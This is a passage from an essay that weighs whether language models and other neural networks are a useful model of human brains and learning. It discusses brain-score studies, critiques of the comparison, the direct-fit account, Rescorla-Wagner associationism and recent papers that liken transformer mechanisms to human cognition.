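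For language, the trend seems to be the opposite. *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (2025) compared 22 language models with magnetic recordings of brain activity in people listening to ten hours of audiobooks. The models' early layers best matched the brain's early responses, and the deeper layers its later ones. How well the order matched depended on the models' size and how much preceding text they could use. A match in timing is more impressive than one overall score because it is harder to get by accident. The study calls the likeness a "partial convergence" and compares it with the wings of bats and birds, which evolved separately.

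Scores for how well language models predict brain activity can also mislead. In 2024, Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues re-examined recordings that an influential study had used. Brain activity changes slowly, so it is similar at moments close together. When researchers picked test moments at random, a trivial measure of closeness in time predicted the activity better than the language models did. Even untrained models had scored well, but their scores reflected little more than the length of a sentence and its position in the passage.

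### Whether it is wrong to talk about "training" people

The neuroscientist and cognitive scientist Olivia Guest objects to the comparison at a more basic level. *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* (Guest, 2026) defines AI as a relationship in which an artefact appears to do some of people's mental work. By this definition an alarm clock is AI, since it does the job of a knocker-upper, someone workers once paid to wake them by tapping on their windows. Guest judges the relationship by its effect on people. For example, a calculator harms a child who uses it instead of learning to add, but not an adult who can already add.

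In the preprint of the same paper, Guest argues that testing networks with the methods of psychology "begs the question", because it assumes that the networks have a psychology to test. Guest also thinks that correlations with human data are a poor guide to whether a machine is like a person, and that treating AI as an independent mind hides the people whose labour it depends on.

Guest is right that a correlation isn't enough. But an experiment can test for a likeness between networks and people without assuming it. When Geirhos and colleagues showed a network an image of a cat with an elephant's skin, it could have behaved like a person, but it didn't. We can't predict the result of such an experiment from a definition of AI.

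Other critics worry about how the comparison affects our view of people. Alexis Baria and Keith Cross argued in 2021 that describing the brain as a computer makes the mind seem simpler than it is and the computer seem wiser. Sam Altman's remark that it takes a lot of energy to "train a human" is the sort of language they had in mind. People spoke of training dogs, soldiers and doctors long before they spoke of training networks, and the word suits a child practising the piano, but it describes childhood as a whole badly. Developers choose a network's objective and usually stop its learning when they release it, whereas children have aims of their own and never stop learning.

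A comparison can be useful and still hide something. Thinking of the heart as a pump helped people understand the circulation of the blood, but it gave them no reason to suspect that the heart also releases a hormone, which researchers discovered only around 1980. The sensible response was to keep the comparison for blood flow and drop it elsewhere.

This objection applies to both arguments about the brain. Some people call evolution "pretraining" or say that the brain has excellent hyperparameters, while others call the brain a text predictor. Both groups describe a living thing as a machine, and the first group's admiration for the brain doesn't make its description more accurate.

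### Brains and networks as "direct fit"

Several researchers accept most of these differences and still defend the comparison. *Direct-fit to nature* (Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein, 2020) argues that brains and artificial networks belong to one family of models, which learn by adjusting enormous numbers of parameters to fit the world. It estimates that a cubic millimetre of cortex has about 50,000 neurons with some 6,000 adjustable synapses each, or about 300 million in total.

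They contrast this with how scientists like to explain things. If you know that a thrown ball follows a parabola, you can use a few measurements to predict its path far beyond the last one. A direct-fit model bends a very flexible curve to fit a huge number of measurements, without looking for the rule, so it predicts well between them but badly outside their range. With enough varied examples, nearly everything in ordinary life will fall between examples the model has already been fitted to.

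Hasson and colleagues' main example is a network that learned to recognise faces from 200 million pictures of 8 million people. It could then recognise new people with 95 to 99 per cent accuracy on standard tests. If researchers trained it only on Western faces, it would do worse on East Asian ones, as people with similar experience do. People recognise only about 5,000 faces, and Hasson and colleagues predict that the same network would perform more like a person if it learned from about that many.

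Direct fit challenges the idea that the brain's abilities must come from elegant design. On this account, what looks like design comes from "mindless" adjustment to a structured world. This supports a lower opinion of the brain's initial design, but not of the finished brain, which has far too many connections to be called simple.

The account's weakness is that it explains learning best when the learner has seen a great many examples, yet children learn grammar from a tiny fraction of the language that a leading model is trained on. Hasson and colleagues also acknowledge that brains and networks differ considerably in their circuits, learning rules and objectives. Grouping them in such a broad family therefore shows roughly what kind of process learning is, but not whether any two members of the family follow the same procedure.

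### Rats, bells and prediction errors

In *The New Associationism*, Rothschild makes a more cautious case. He accepts that networks train on vastly more data than people do, use learning algorithms with no known counterpart in biology, and fail in ways that people don't. He asks what we would learn if AI were a good model of human learning, without trying to show that it is.

His answer is a modest form of associationism, the old theory that people and animals learn by gradually adjusting associations in response to experience. Psychologists already had a formula for this in 1972, when Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published a model of how animals learn that one event predicts another. In a simple version, *V* is how strongly a dog expects food when it hears a bell:

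change in *V* = learning rate × (food received − *V*)

If the learning rate is 0.2 and the food counts as 1, the dog's expectation rises from 0 to 0.2 after one meal, to 0.36 after the second and to 0.49 after the third. It rises by less each time because the error shrinks. Gradient descent adjusts the taxi-fare network in essentially the same way, by a fraction of its error.

Less obviously, the formula also predicts that if one signal already makes an animal fully expect something, the animal will learn nothing about a second signal that arrives with the first, because there is no error left. Leon Kamin had found this in the 1960s. Rats that had learned to expect a shock after a noise learned very little about a light that researchers later added to the noise.

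This is better evidence of a shared procedure than any brain score, because the experiment changed one thing and the formula explains the result. But it concerns a single layer of associations, which doesn't need backpropagation, so it can't show that the brain trains many layers as a deep network does.

Rich Sutton, who wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, objects that animals don't learn from examples with the right answers attached. "Squirrels don't go to school," he said in a 2025 interview. Rothschild replies that the brain may produce its own answers. If it constantly predicts what it will see and hear, it can check those predictions against what it sees and hears next. Dopamine neurons also seem to signal errors in predicting rewards. In experiments with monkeys, they fired when juice arrived unexpectedly and briefly stopped firing when expected juice didn't come.

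Rothschild places his comparison at Marr's computational level, which concerns what a system computes rather than how, although "reduce your prediction errors little by little" roughly describes a procedure. That description is too rough to support the claim that the brain works simply, but it weakens an argument, going back to Plato, that much of our knowledge must be innate because no learning process could account for it. Rothschild accepts that people may still have innate biases about numbers, objects or other minds, but anyone who claims they do now needs direct evidence.

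### Sripada and Lewis's cognitive cousins

In a 2026 paper, Chandra Sripada and Richard Lewis, a psychologist and linguist at the University of Michigan, argue that language models and people share core principles of thought. Sripada calls the models our "cognitive cousins" in his interview with Carroll.

One of these principles is the division between fast, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. Psychologists study it with the Stroop task, in which people see a word such as "red" printed in blue ink and have to name the ink colour. They read the word automatically, which interferes with naming the colour. Sripada's laboratory gave a small language model a sentence about a red crayon, which it would normally complete with "red", but first gave it a rule that swapped the colour names. The researchers found one set of pathways that pushed towards the automatic answer and another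 that applied the rule. When they made the rule very long, as one might to overload a person, the model got worse at trials where the rule and the habit conflicted.

Lewis studies memory in reading. People slow down at "were" in the ungrammatical sentence "The problem in the classrooms were solved", because "classrooms" is plural and looks like a possible subject. At the same point, a transformer's attention spreads from "problem" to "classrooms". Wendy Sutton reports in *What AI is teaching us about the human mind* that such patterns inside the model predict how long readers' eyes stay on particular words.

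Imitation is a less likely explanation here, since text doesn't record how long anyone looked at it. It is still possible, because writers avoid sentences they find hard to read, and a model may learn that such sentences are rare.

Sripada also sees a likeness in how transformers and human thought are organised. Psychologists have long modelled thinking as a "production system", which keeps a description of the current situation and applies a large set of if-then rules to it. A robot that makes tea this way might have the rules "if the kettle is empty, fill it" and "if the water is cold, boil it". If somebody drops ice into the kettle, the robot will boil the water again without special instructions. In a transformer, each layer makes small additions to a running description of the text, and makes larger ones where the description matches a learned pattern more closely. But engineers built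 the running description into the transformer, so it didn't emerge through learning.

Sripada cites a proposal by Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins to explain why such different systems should end up alike. They propose that a very hard problem has few solutions, so learners that solve it will tend to resemble each other, while an easy problem can be solved in many ways. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) offers some support. It finds that language models develop specialised parts, as the brain has, and suggests that a feature that appears under such different pressures may be a general principle of intelligence. But the decline of brain scores in vision counts against the proposal, because the networks that solved the problem best became less like the brain.

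Other evidence is also mixed. *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (2026) gave people, language models and small transformers problems such as working out that A beats C when A beats B and B beats C. All three did better when the answer agreed with what they already knew. The researchers trained the small transformers themselves, so those models are very unlikely to have learned this tendency from human writing. But *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026), which tested how an earlier appearance of a word affects the response to it later, found that people fell between models trained to follow instructions and models without that training, matching neither. Lappin's *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) concludes from recent research that language models, however fluent, tend to handle language differently from people.

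Sripada tells Carroll that he was deliberately presenting one side, and calls the amount of data that models need an "embarrassment" for his position. Using the philosopher John Locke's image of the mind's furniture, he distinguishes how a mind acquires its contents from how those contents end up arranged. A language model may learn differently from people, using far more data, and still end up with similar procedures, which would partly support both arguments about the brain.

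### If the comparison fails

If the critics are right that networks have nothing useful in common with brains, not even the problem they learn to solve, then a simple mechanism in a network is no reason to think that the brain's workings are simple. But the trillions of tokens that a network needs are also no reason to think that the brain learns well. People who dismiss AI's successes because "it's nothing like a brain" therefore can't cite the amount of data AI needs as proof of how good the brain is.

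Even if the comparison fails completely, AI progress would still give us reason to see the brain as less exceptional, though not to change our view of how it works. If a machine can hold a conversation, that ability is less rare than it was. The less the machine resembles a brain, the stronger the evidence that conversation doesn't require one.

The comparison is more likely to fail only in part, which would affect the two arguments unequally. If people and machines face the same learning problem but solve it differently, we can't infer that the brain is simple because the machine is. The argument for thinking more of the brain would only be weakened. Engineers' difficulties with networks would no longer show that the brain's settings were hard to find, but people's need for less data would still count in the brain's favour.

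The comparison may also hold for only some abilities. *Position* (2026) argues that language models learn much as people acquire habits, gradually and through repetition, rather than as the hippocampus records an event after one exposure. If that is right, a language model is better evidence about how you learned to type than about how you remember your first day at work.

Someone who is unsure whether a comparison is valid can still use it, but should change their mind by less. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a machine's need for vast amounts of text raised the probability that people learn language exceptionally efficiently from 50 to 80 per cent. If the comparison is worthless, the estimate should stay at 50. Someone who thinks there is an even chance that it is valid, and whose confidence in it doesn't depend on the machine's result, should end up halfway:

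0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 50% = 65%

Evidence that the brain's workings are simple should also be given less weight, and usually the reduction should be larger, because it is harder to show that brains and neural networks use the same procedure than that they solve the same problem.
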